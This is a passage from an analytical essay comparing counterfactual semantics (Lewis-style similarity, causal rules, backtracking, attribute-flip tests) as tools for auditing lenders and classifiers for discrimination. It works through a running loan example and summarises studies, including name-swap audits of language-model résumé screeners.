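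The paper's ordering doesn't reproduce Lewis's 1979 ranking, though. Suppose the only rule is that missiles launch if and only if Nixon presses the button. A state where he presses it and nothing launches breaks the rule but preserves the fact that no missiles launched, so it is among the closest to the actual state. The ordering therefore implies only that there might have been a holocaust if Nixon had pressed the button, unless we add to the antecedent that the button still works. Lewis gave such matching facts little or no weight so that the launch would follow.

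### Actual causes without interventions

The main theorem concerns actual causes, the causes of a particular outcome on a particular occasion. The usual starting point is the "but for" test from law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Her rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it anyway.

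Halpern's definition of actual cause deals with this by holding some facts fixed. A set of facts X caused an outcome if:

1. X and the outcome both occurred.
2. We can intervene to change X, while holding some other variables at their actual values, so that the outcome doesn't occur.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies the second condition.

Suzy's throw passes the test because Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and stop Suzy from throwing, the bottle doesn't break. Billy's throw fails because Suzy's rock still hits the bottle if he doesn't throw.

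Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues replaced the second and third conditions with ordinary counterfactuals. Their theorem applies when each rule has the form "p if and only if ...", no statement has more than one such rule, and the causal graph that we can read off these rules is acyclic. The cause may include only statements that have their own rule. Statements without one are background conditions. Under these assumptions, X is an actual cause of an outcome exactly when:

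1. X is true.
2. If every part of X had been reversed and the background had stayed the same, the outcome might not have occurred.
3. However we had set the statements in any smaller part of X, with the same background, the outcome would still have occurred.

The third condition includes the case where we set nothing at all, which guarantees that the outcome actually occurred.

The word "might" in the second condition determines which facts are held fixed. In one of the closest states where Suzy doesn't throw, the rule about when Billy's rock hits the bottle still holds, and the bottle shatters. In another, that rule is dropped but his rock still doesn't hit, so the bottle survives. The bottle might therefore have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. If Billy had not thrown, no other fact would have had to change, and the bottle would still have shattered.

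*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives a more general definition. Under this definition, A is a cause of B if there is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. As before, A must contain nothing unnecessary. The definition can be used with any theory of counterfactuals, including Lewis's. Halpern and Pass proved that it agrees with Halpern's original definition when the closest worlds follow the equations of an acyclic causal model and C comes from a suitably restricted list.

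Halpern and Pass point out that the definition becomes trivial without the restriction on C. Suppose the refused applicant has brown eyes. Then the statement "the applicant has brown eyes or the lender approved" is true. If we hold that statement fixed and suppose the applicant doesn't have brown eyes, it follows that the lender approved. Brown eyes would therefore be a cause of the refusal, as would any other trait the applicant has.

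Holding facts fixed also lets us separate the routes by which an attribute affects a decision. In one of the paper's examples, gender affects a loan decision through salary and through how reliable the applicant seems. To isolate the effect through salary, we hold perceived reliability at its actual value. This requires knowing that there are two routes and which variables lie on each.

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues also proved that the problem of checking whether a statement in their language is true is PSPACE-complete. The input is the statement, a finite state and a finite list of rules from which the alternative states can draw their causal bases. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some power of the input's size, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest among them.

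The difficulty comes from the number of states. Each rule can be present or absent and each statement true or false, so 20 rules and 20 statements give up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. Checking takes polynomial time if someone lists all the states and their ordering in advance, but the list may be enormous. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues instead translate the problem into a standard one about logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists", so that software for such formulas could solve it. Their test for actual causes never puts one counterfactual inside another and needs a simpler kind of formula. They had not yet measured how long this takes in practice.

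### A proxy and two rules

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues don't apply their semantics to discrimination, and the following case isn't in their paper. Let a mean that an applicant belongs to group 1, q that the applicant lives in a favoured postcode, and y that the lender approves. All three are false. The causal base contains two rules:

- q if and only if a, a social rule by which only members of group 1 live in favoured postcodes.
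- y if and only if q, the classifier's rule, by which the lender approves only people from those postcodes.

If a had been true, there are four combinations of q and y to consider.

| True statements | Rules that can be kept | Facts that change | Among the closest? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Classifier's rule | a | Yes | Refuse |
| a, q | Social rule | a, q | Yes | Refuse |
| a, q, y | Both | a, q, y | Yes | Approve |
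| a, y | Neither | a, y | No | Approve |

The last combination isn't among the closest because the first changes fewer facts and keeps more rules. The other three are incomparable, since each step down the table from the first to the third either trades one rule for another or keeps an additional rule but also changes another fact. So if the applicant had belonged to group 1, the lender might have approved and might have refused.

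An auditor who has tested the classifier can reasonably also assume that its rule stays the same. This rules out the second combination, in which the applicant has a favoured postcode but the lender refuses anyway. The first and third remain, so the answer is still open. The auditor can know exactly how the classifier works and still not know whether the applicant would have had a different postcode.

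If the antecedent keeps the social rule as well, only the third combination is left, and the lender would have approved. An intervention that sets a to true gives the same answer, so the lender violates counterfactual fairness. The lender might prefer an antecedent that keeps the classifier's rule and the applicant's actual postcode. Only the first combination satisfies that antecedent, and the lender would have refused. The semantics can express both versions of the question, but it doesn't determine which one a court should ask.

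We can also ask whether belonging to the wrong group caused the refusal. The theorem doesn't apply yet, because a has no rule of its own. We can make it apply by adding a background statement b, which is also false, and the rule "a if and only if b". If a had been true and b still false, we would have to drop the new rule, but the same three combinations of a, q and y would be closest. The lender approves in one of them, so the refusal might not have occurred, which makes the applicant's group an actual cause of it. This finding is weaker than the claim that the lender would have approved. Suzy's throw was likewise a cause even though the bottle would have shattered without it.

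If we delete the social rule from the base and leave every fact as it was, the postcode no longer has a rule, so under the theorem it is a background condition and keeps its actual value. If the applicant had belonged to group 1, only the fact a would need to change, and the lender would still have refused, so the applicant's group is no longer a cause of the refusal. The facts and the classifier are the same in both versions, so the verdict depends only on whether the base contains the social rule.

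We can therefore drop the do-operator, but we still need the causal rules. The base also has to contain the exact rules, so an auditor of the lender that uses scores would still have to choose between the shift and reversal models.

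## Keeping causal laws fixed and changing the starting conditions

We can make an antecedent true by replacing an equation or dropping a causal rule, or we can keep every law and suppose that the starting conditions were different. Counterfactuals evaluated in the second way are called backtracking counterfactuals. In a deterministic world these are the only two options, because the laws and the starting conditions together settle everything that happens. Lewis preferred a small violation of law. More recently, philosophers such as Cian Dorr and Barry Loewer have argued for changing the starting conditions instead.

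Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, gave the first general definition of backtracking for structural causal models. In their firing squad example, a court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. If we intervene only to stop the first rifleman from shooting, the second still shoots and the prisoner still dies. Backtracking instead keeps the law that both riflemen shoot whenever the captain signals. If the first rifleman didn't shoot, then the court gave no order, the captain didn't signal and the prisoner lives.

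### The backtracking conditional

Usually many different backgrounds would make the antecedent true, so we need a way to weigh them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a backtracking conditional, P_B(u* | u), which gives the probability of each alternative background u* when the actual background is u. One natural choice is

P_B(u* | u) = exp(−d(u*, u)) / Z,

where d is a distance between backgrounds and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Closer backgrounds are then more probable. This does the work of Lewis's similarity ordering, but it compares only background conditions and produces probabilities instead of a ranking. Other choices are possible. At one extreme, P_B(u* | u) = P(u*), so the actual background has no influence on the alternative.

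The calculation has three steps, like the interventional one.

| Step | Intervention | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abduction: infer the actual background from the facts | Cross-world abduction: infer the actual and alternative backgrounds together, from the facts and the antecedent |
| 2 | Action: replace the antecedent variable's equation | Marginalisation: sum over the possible actual backgrounds, which leaves a distribution over alternative ones |
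| 3 | Prediction: solve the altered equations with the actual background | Prediction: solve the original equations with the alternative backgrounds |

Suppose the refused applicant had scored 60. In the shift model, X = 50 + 10S + 10U, and we now give group its own background variable, S = U_S. The facts imply that U_S = 0 and U = 0.2. This is the only possible actual background, so marginalisation changes nothing. Two alternative backgrounds give a score of 60. In one, the applicant is still in group 0 but U = 1, and in the other, the applicant is in group 1 and U = 0. The lender approves either way, but we don't know which group the applicant would have belonged to.

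That depends on the distance. If the distance is the change in U plus a penalty c for changing group, the first alternative is at a distance of 0.8 and the second at 0.2 + c. The probability that the applicant would have been in group 0 is then 92% with c = 3 and 35% with c = 0. An intervention on the score would leave the applicant in group 0 with certainty.

*A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025) proves that if the facts determine the background exactly, the interventional answer is always one of the backtracking solutions. Halpern and Pass point out that by holding more variables fixed, we can move gradually from allowing backtracking to forbidding it.

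We can also backtrack from the original antecedent, "if the applicant had belonged to group 1". U_S then changes to 1, and if U stays at 0.2, the score is 62, the same as under an intervention. But the backtracking conditional may also let U vary. If its counterfactual value U* is normally distributed around 0.2, the chance of approval is 98% with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 58% with a standard deviation of 1. Backtracking from this antecedent therefore still changes the applicant's group, and it also requires us to choose how far the rest of the background may vary.

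Some antecedents cannot be made true by changing the background while keeping the causal laws fixed. For example, no background makes our lender refuse an applicant who scores 62, whereas an intervention can force any combination of values.

### Different causes, same answers

Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard backtracking as a complement to interventions, useful for diagnosing how an outcome could have come about. They also proved that it can't reveal causal structure. If two models produce the same observed values under all background conditions, backtracking gives the same answers for both, even if their causal graphs differ.

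This matters for the lender. Suppose that, unlike in the shift model, employers ignore group, and place of birth determines both a person's group and part of their pay:

S = U_S and X = 50 + 10U_S + 10U.

Every background leads to the same group and score as before. If we intervene to put the applicant in group 1, the score is 62 in the shift model but stays at 52 in the new one. If we backtrack and keep U at 0.2, the score is 62 in both. An auditor who relied on backtracking would report the same thing whether or not group had any effect on pay.

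Von Kügelgen and colleagues think backtracking counterfactuals should be easier to identify from data, because we only need to know which observed values each background produces. Our lender still can't learn this from its records, because they fit the shift model and the reversal model equally well.

Psychological experiments also suggest that people don't usually mean a backtracking counterfactual when they complain of discrimination. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite work by Tobias Gerstenberg and others, who found that people backtrack more when asked about the causes of the antecedent, and that most people don't backtrack when asked about its effects. The refused applicant is asking about the effects of belonging to a group.

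### Opportunity and effort

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) instead use backtracking to ask what else would have had to differ if a person had kept the same protected attribute but received a different decision. In a 2023 workshop abstract, *Backtracking Counterfactual Fairness*, they asked, "would changing your predicted outcome place an undue burden on you?"

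Their example is an employer who offers a job to anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority. Only minority candidates therefore need to be qualified to get an offer. We can describe this inequality without imagining anyone in a different group.

To make it exact, Bynum and colleagues divide the background variables into those a person could change and those they couldn't. They then choose an opportunity set O, the changeable features that they think represent opportunity for the decision in question. A person's counterfactual opportunity to get decision y* is the distribution

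P(O* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a),

where Ŷ is the actual decision, Ŷ* the alternative one, X the person's features and A the protected attribute. In words, it describes what O would probably have looked like if this person had received y*. Individual equality of opportunity requires this distribution to be the same as the whole population's distribution of O* given y*. The group version requires it to be the same for every group.

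The effort required is the distance between the person's actual O and this distribution, measured by a cost function that the auditor chooses. Groups have equal effort if moving from one decision to the other takes the same effort for each group.

In their experiments, Bynum and colleagues use a backtracking conditional that keeps the unchangeable background variables fixed and redraws the others from their distribution in the population. They intend this to represent what a person could change, without assuming that small changes are more likely than large ones.

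Some decisions are impossible for some people. For example, no change in qualifications would make the employer reject a majority candidate, so that candidate's opportunity to be rejected is undefined.

### How far the refused applicant falls short

In the shift model, members of group 0 need a U of at least 1 to reach the cut-off of 60, and members of group 1 need a U of at least 0. The refused applicant has a U of 0.2, which is 0.8 below the minimum for group 0.

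The shortfall is the same in the reversal model, because the two models differ only for group 1. Keeping the group fixed therefore avoids the question of whether the counterpart would have scored 62 or 58. But a shortfall of 0.8 is just the missing 8 points in different units, and the auditor could have read those points off the lender's records. An applicant from group 1 who also scored 52 has a U of −0.8 and the same shortfall, so this comparison shows no disadvantage.

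The disadvantage appears when we compare people with equal backgrounds. Someone in group 1 with a U of 0.2 gets the loan in the shift model but not in the reversal model. We no longer ask what the applicant would have been like in group 1, but to choose a fair comparison we still need to know who in group 1 has an equivalent background, and the two models disagree about that as before.

The result also depends on how we measure effort. Suppose we redraw U from a standard normal distribution, keep the draws that lead to approval, and take their average distance from the person's actual U. The refused applicant's effort is then about 1.3, and that of the group 1 applicant with the same score is about 1.6. Both are 8 points short, but the member of the favoured group seems to need more effort because successful draws in group 1 lie further above the cut-off on average. If we measured only the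 smallest change that leads to approval, both would need 0.8.

### Why a random decision can fail

Bynum and colleagues tested their criteria on two artificial hiring datasets of 500 records each, with age group as the protected attribute. Each applicant has two qualifications. Job success also depends on unobserved circumstances, some related to age and some not. In the balanced scenario, neither qualification depends on the age-related circumstances. In the unbalanced scenario, the first qualification does, perhaps because some age groups had less access to training.

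They fitted linear regressions that predicted success from various subsets of the features, always leaving out age group. The opportunity set contained qualifications and the circumstances unrelated to age. For each applicant, they measured how far the distribution of O* was from the corresponding distribution for an age group.

In the balanced scenario, every model that did not use age-related circumstances satisfied individual equality of opportunity. In the unbalanced scenario, no model did, not even a random predictor. After the unbalanced qualification was removed from the opportunity set, models could pass if they used neither that qualification nor the age-related circumstances.

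The measurements of effort were less consistent. Changing the decision generally took more effort in the unbalanced scenario for individuals, but often took more in the balanced one for groups, even with the same model. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they measured individuals or groups.

They found a similar pattern in a random sample of 5,000 records from the law-school data that Kusner and colleagues used. They compared four predictors: a random one, one that used all the features, one that used only the LSAT score and GPA, and one that was counterfactually fair in the standard sense. When the opportunity set contained only the background variables behind the LSAT score and GPA, the random and counterfactually fair predictors both passed. When they added the LSAT score itself, all four failed.

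The lending example shows why. Suppose the lender approves applicants by lottery, with the same chance for everyone. If the opportunity set contains only U, the lottery passes, because approved applicants have the same distribution of U in both groups. If it contains the score, the lottery fails, because approved members of group 1 still score 10 points higher on average, a difference that no decision rule caused.

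Bynum and colleagues conclude that in such cases fairness requires changing whatever produced the imbalance. That seems right if the imbalance is unjust. But if every possible lender fails the test, a failure doesn't show that this lender did anything wrong. The auditor also has to decide whether the score belongs in the opportunity set, which is much the same as deciding whether the lender may rely on it.

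The criteria can also be too easy to pass. Suppose the lottery approves 10% of group 0 and 90% of group 1. If the opportunity set contains only U, approved applicants still have the same distribution of U in both groups, and so do refused applicants. The lender satisfies equality of opportunity and equality of effort while discriminating openly, because the definitions compare what people would be like if they got the loan and don't account for how likely they are to get it. An auditor would also need to check approval rates.

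### What the auditor still has to supply

Bynum and colleagues don't intervene on race, so they don't have to assume modularity, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. But we still need the structural causal model's equations to infer an applicant's background and to work out what a different background would have led to. We also have to separate what the applicant could have changed from what they couldn't. In the hiring scenarios, Bynum and colleagues could stipulate which circumstances were unrelated to age, but a real applicant's ambition or choice of career may be partly a response to how employers treat their group.

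The analyst must also choose a backtracking conditional, and recent work shows that this choice matters a lot. Fatemi and colleagues give an example from a German credit dataset. A 24-year-old woman wanted to borrow $4,308 over 48 months, and a model classified her as high-risk. They assumed a causal graph in which gender and age affect the loan amount, which in turn affects the repayment period. They estimated the equations from the data, held her gender fixed, and looked for the closest case that the model would classify as low-risk.

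| What has to be close | Age | Loan | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed features only | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 |
| Background variables only | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 |
| Both, with a weight of 1 on background | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 |
| Both, with a weight of 1.2 on background | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 |

Fatemi and colleagues prefer to combine the two kinds of closeness. They argue that a useful explanation should keep her monthly payment near the original $90. Their two solutions raise it by 38% and 25%, compared with 46% when only the observed features count. The solution that considers only background variables stays closest to $90, lowering the payment by just 15%, but it requires her to be three years older.

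De Aguas and Jullum (2026) propose limiting such changes by specifying which background variables may differ, in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*. They think unrestricted backtracking is too permissive because it lets conditions unrelated to the antecedent vary. But a restriction can make the antecedent impossible. If only our applicant's group may change, the score can be 52 or 62 but not 60.

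De Aguas and Jullum used census data to test several restrictions on a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For 200 people with an unfavourable prediction, they calculated each person's chance of a favourable one under alternative backgrounds. When the alternatives were independent of the actual background, the average chance was 7.6% if only the background variable for education could change and 8.9% if all the background variables could. When the alternatives had to resemble the actual background closely (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), the averages fell to 3.2% and 5.1%. The required resemblance affected the averages more than the choice of variables did.

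We can't determine from data how strong the resemblance should be, because nobody observes a person's actual and alternative backgrounds together. De Aguas and Jullum also asked how often people who went from an unfavourable to a favourable prediction would have had at least a bachelor's degree in the alternative case. When they used only the separate distributions of actual and alternative cases, without knowing which belonged together, the answer could be anything from 0% to 100% in 16 of 18 settings.

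Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, found a similar sensitivity in two small artificial models. They suggest choosing the alternative backgrounds that require the least total change from those compatible with the facts. This gives the auditor a definite rule, but they acknowledge that minimising change is a modelling choice. The auditor also has to decide how to measure change. Liu, Fatemi and Sra assume that the causal graph, the equations and the distribution of backgrounds are known.

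In *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects*, Peña (2026) calls the dependence on a backtracking conditional "a feature, not a limitation". Peña's example is a company that wants to know how working from home affects productivity. It could subsidise home offices or offer flexible childcare, and each policy would change employees' circumstances differently. The company can represent each policy by a different backtracking conditional and compare the results.

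That is a good reason to allow several conditionals when choosing between policies. But the refused applicant is asking about a decision the lender has already made, and no policy determines how the applicant's background would have been different. So the applicant and the lender can each propose a conditional that favours their side, just as they could with Kroedel and Huber's weights.

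## Changing only the protected attribute in the classifier's input

In the attribute-flip test, an auditor changes only the protected attribute in an application and checks whether the classifier's output changes. Unlike interventions, Lewis's 1979 ranking and backtracking, this test requires no knowledge of how the applicant's features came about. It uses a similarity counterfactual in which closeness means agreement on the other features, so the closest profile in the other group differs only in the protected attribute.

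### A logic of classifiers

Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, make this exact for classifiers whose inputs are yes-or-no features. Their possible worlds are the possible inputs. An input s is the set of features that are true of an applicant, and a function f gives each input a decision. Similarity is a count:

sim(s, s′) = the number of features on which s and s′ agree.

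"If A were true, C would be true" holds at an input s when, among the inputs where A is true, C is true at all those most similar to s. If there are finitely many features and all of them count toward similarity, this conditional satisfies the principles of Lewis's logic. Any two inputs can be compared by their similarity to s, unlike the states of facts and rules in Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues' semantics.

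Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if some possible input differs from the actual one only in protected features and gets a different decision. Their example is Alice, who has a job and rents a flat in the city centre. The classifier accepts applicants who have a job and are either male or property owners, so it rejects her. Liu and Lorini treat both sex and location as protected, but location doesn't affect the decision, so the table needs only the four combinations of the unprotected features.

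| Employed | Owns property | Decision for a woman | Decision for a man | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Accept | Accept | No |
| Yes | No | Reject | Accept | Yes |
| No | Yes | Reject | Reject | No |
| No | No | Reject | Reject | No |

Alice is in the second row. The closest male input is an employed man without property, whom the classifier accepts. So the classifier would have accepted Alice if she had been male, which makes its rejection of her biased. The man's acceptance also counts as biased, because changing his sex would reverse it.

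The bank could truthfully reply that Alice would have got the loan if she had owned her flat. Liu and Lorini call both her sex and her not owning the flat contrastive explanations, meaning minimal sets of features whose reversal changes the decision. They proved that a decision is biased exactly when it has a contrastive explanation made up only of protected features. Alice's sex is such an explanation, so the decision is biased even though the bank's reply is true.

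Their models can leave out impossible inputs, such as pregnant men, which can hide bias. Suppose the form also asks about pregnancy and Alice is pregnant. No possible male input matches her on everything else, so the rejection doesn't count as biased, even though the classifier would accept the closest man. An auditor can avoid this by treating pregnancy as a protected attribute too.

### What a changed output proves

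The second row proves that the classifier itself uses sex in its decision about someone like Alice. One changed output is enough to prove this, without any assumptions about society.

An unchanged output proves much less than a changed one. An auditor who tested only property owners and unemployed people would find no bias in this classifier. An auditor would have to compare about a million pairs of inputs to establish by queries alone that a classifier with 20 other yes-or-no features never uses sex. A decision can also stay the same while the score behind it changes, so auditors should compare scores where they can.

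Liu and Lorini acknowledge that changing a field is still an intervention, but it is an intervention on a program rather than a person. The program stays the same when its input changes, so modularity isn't in doubt. The auditor can also run it twice and see both outputs, whereas nobody ever sees what one applicant would have scored in both groups.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that if we set all of a classifier's inputs, intervening is equivalent to selecting cases that already have those inputs:

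P(Ŷ = y | do(X = x)) = P(Ŷ = y | X = x).

The classifier therefore treats an invented application the same as a real one with the same contents. Matching real applications in only one feature doesn't generally lead to the same treatment. For example, real applicants from a richer postcode tend to have higher incomes, but changing the postcode field doesn't change the income field.

One entry on a form doesn't cause the others, so the rival theories of counterfactuals all select the same edited application here, whether they use interventions, Lewis's similarity ranking or a count of matching features.

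### Why the lender passes

*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) notes that a test for explicit use of an attribute requires the attribute to be an input. Our lender's classifier has no field for group, so the lender passes the test whether the gap arises because employers underpay group 0 or because of the lender's own advertising.

The test can also fail a lender that is counterfactually fair. In the shift model, a lender achieves counterfactual fairness by deducting 10 points from every group 1 score. It refuses a group 1 applicant who scored 62, because the adjusted score is 52. If the auditor changes only the group, the lender approves, because the score stays at 62 with no deduction. But if this applicant had really belonged to group 0, the score would have been 52, and the lender would still have refused.

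Ceragioli and Primiero remark in a footnote that ignoring the connections between features makes counterfactual and individual fairness indistinguishable. The counterpart then has the same qualifications as the original profile. If the similarity measure used for individual fairness gives the protected attribute no weight, the distance between the two profiles is zero, so individual fairness already requires treating them equally.

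They restore the difference with causal labels, which are statements attached to a query about which features directly cause which. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

1. Give the protected attribute its new value and delete any arrows into it.
2. Remove every feature that the attribute affects, directly or indirectly.
3. Ask the classifier for a probability based on what remains.
4. Compare this with the original probability, allowing a small difference if desired.

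Proof rules check that the reduced profile contains only what the labels permit. In their example, a married man with a doctorate, an income of 65,000 and five years' experience has a 60% chance of getting a loan. They remove income and experience, which they treat as effects of marital status, to find out what his chance would have been if he had been divorced. It is still 60%, so the classifier passes the test for him.

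The labels amount to a causal graph without equations, so the auditor doesn't have to choose between the shift and reversal models. But removing features also removes information. Our lender uses only the score, so if group affects the score, nothing remains to base a decision on. The second query also changes marital status and omits features at the same time, so a man with an unusually high income might get a lower probability because his income is missing. An auditor could check for this by also running the reduced profile with the original marital status.

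### Neutralising proxies through queries alone

Another way to extend the test is to change the proxies along with the attribute. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, divides a candidate's features into merit features, which a fair system may use, and protected proxies, which should not affect the outcome. The auditor scores each candidate twice, the second time with the proxies set to a privileged group's values:

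Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x with privileged proxies).

A negative Δ means the proxies lowered the score. The auditor flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

Barach tried this on a logistic regression trained on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, treating a positive prediction as a decision to advance a job candidate. The model advanced 12.8% of 14,653 test cases. Changing the proxies reversed 8.0% of all decisions. The average Δ was +7.5 points for men and −8.0 for women. When Barach ranked the decisions by the size of Δ, the top 5% contained 55% of the rejected candidates who would have advanced with privileged proxies, compared with 6% when the decisions were ranked by group membership.

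Ranking by Δ placed a reversed decision above an unreversed one 96% of the time, compared with 67% for ranking by group membership. Barach defines a biased decision as one that this same change of proxies reverses, so the figures show only that a large Δ often moves a score across the cut-off. They don't show that the method finds independently established discrimination.

The direction of the reversals is also surprising. Although everyone had received supposedly privileged values, 7.1% of decisions changed from approval to rejection and only 0.9% from rejection to approval. Age may be the reason. Barach coded being 40 or over as a disadvantage, but older workers often earn more, so treating them as younger could lower their scores. Reversing every flagged decision would cut the share of candidates who advance from 12.8% to about 6.6%. The rate at which women advance would rise from 8% to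 45% of the rate for men, still short of the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb.

The "proxies" in this experiment were the flags for sex, race and age themselves, so it was an attribute-flip test on three attributes at once. The experiment counted education and working hours as merit. Barach attributes the remaining gap to the correlation between such merit features and the protected attributes.

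Barach says the method needs only query access, without a causal model or a similarity measure. But someone has to decide which features count as merit and which as proxies, and for our lender that decision determines the result. If the score counts as merit, the auditor has nothing to neutralise and the lender passes. If it counts as a proxy, the auditor might set every score to group 1's mean of 60. The lender would then approve everyone, so the auditor would flag every refusal, including the refusals of half of group 1.

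### Who decides what counts as a proxy

Some of the sorting requires no causal knowledge. An auditor can use records to find which features are correlated with the protected attribute, and can query the classifier to find which features it uses. However, Tschantz warns that there are so many ways to measure association that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label features as proxies when they are only weakly related to the attribute.

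Attempts to shorten the list usually rely on causal definitions. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) defines proxy discrimination by interventions on the proxy in a causal graph. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) quotes a definition of a proxy as a descendant of the protected attribute (a feature the attribute affects, directly or indirectly) that "we choose to label as a proxy". Our lender's score could therefore be a proxy in the shift model but not in the advertising story, and we can't tell from the records which is true. The same paper describes a narrower legal definition by Prince and Schwarcz, under which a feature must predict the outcome because the protected attribute has a causal link to that outcome. An auditor also needs causal knowledge to apply this definition.

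The words "we choose" show that causal knowledge isn't enough either. In their causal audit of résumé screeners in *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) treat education and experience as job-related, and names and addresses as proxies. They acknowledge that this is a choice, calling it "one plausible operationalization". An employer who needs staff to live nearby could reasonably classify addresses differently.

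An auditor who neutralises proxies therefore doesn't need causal equations, but a list of proxies based on more than correlation usually relies on causal assumptions. Deciding which of the listed features a lender may still use is a moral judgement.

### Swapping names on résumés

Résumés often have no field for race, so auditors of language models that screen them change the applicant's name instead. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with 14 models and about 6,000 real job postings. They wrote pairs of profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one profile in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model decided whether to offer each candidate a phone interview, across 24,024 pairs.

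GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models either had no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

These averages understate how often a name mattered. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. It favored the White name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, and the average gap reflects only the difference between those two counts. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, treated 15% of its pairs differently. These percentages are more relevant than the average gaps to applicants asking about their own rejections, although some of the differences may be reactions to a particular name and not to race.

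In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, which was comparable to or larger than any group difference they measured. They could not rule out small penalties in the lending and triage rankings.

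They also found that in side-by-side tests, the models ranked four candidates equal every time when the profiles differed only in name, a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what such requests were for, the models usually identified them as fairness tests. A tie is therefore weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants, whose qualifications differ. Vohra and Ravikiran had to estimate the effect on rankings from lists in which the quality of the profiles also varied.

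### Why a name is not the attribute

Replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" changes what a reader may infer about an applicant's race and other traits, but it doesn't change the applicant's race. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers to rate 30 names. The volunteers always identified the intended race, but they read Black-sounding names as lower-status in 56% of ratings and never did so for White-sounding names. They took Hispanic-sounding names to belong to foreign-born people in 95% of ratings. A gap in outcomes between names could therefore be a response to class or nationality. Morla and colleagues say that swapping names isn't the counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues defined.

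Other wording in a résumé can affect a model's estimate more than the name does. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five language models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%. But the versions also described the candidates differently, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues then varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, using four models and two sets of instructions. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and instructions, while the male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four.

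The choice of signal can even change which group seems to benefit. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. They signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each signal changed the answers. The changes for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, but the correlation was only 0.66 for users of the same race with different kinds of signal. On legal questions, some signals made GPT-5.2 more favourable to Black users and others made it less favourable. An auditor who finds no gap with names should therefore try other signals that real applications contain.

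Even with perfect signals, the swap would answer only the question about the classifier, because the rest of the résumé stays the same.

### Does the measure of similarity presuppose a view of fairness?

Fleisher argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that we can't choose a similarity measure for fairness without first deciding what is fair. This would apply even to counting matching features, which looks neutral. Fleisher imagines two universities. One uses a system that has learned from past admissions decisions to prefer white applicants. The system is good at picking successful students, because racism on campus holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores, partly because they had less access to test preparation. Each university treats similar applicants similarly under some measure. The second university's measure, for example, treats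 a white applicant with a test score of 1400 as similar to a Black applicant with 1250. We need a moral judgement to decide which measure is acceptable, so defining fairness as similar treatment is circular.

Dwork and colleagues suggested using the best measure that society can agree on. Fleisher considers another reply, that we can use a measure to collect the judgements we have already made and find decisions that violate them. Fleisher finds this promising, because individual fairness is still useful even if it doesn't define fairness. But it works only if the values involved can be put on a common scale, which Fleisher doubts for many tasks. Learning the measure from people's judgements is also risky, because asking more people doesn't remove a bias they share.

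The charge does little to undermine the question about the classifier. If every combination of features is possible, the closest profile with a different protected attribute is the one that changes nothing else, under any weighted count that gives every other feature some weight. A bank and an applicant can disagree about how much income matters and still agree on which profile to submit. They only have to agree on which attributes are protected, and the law usually lists those. But the test can't distinguish Fleisher's two universities. It would detect the use of race at both, and an auditor would need some other reason to object to only one of them.

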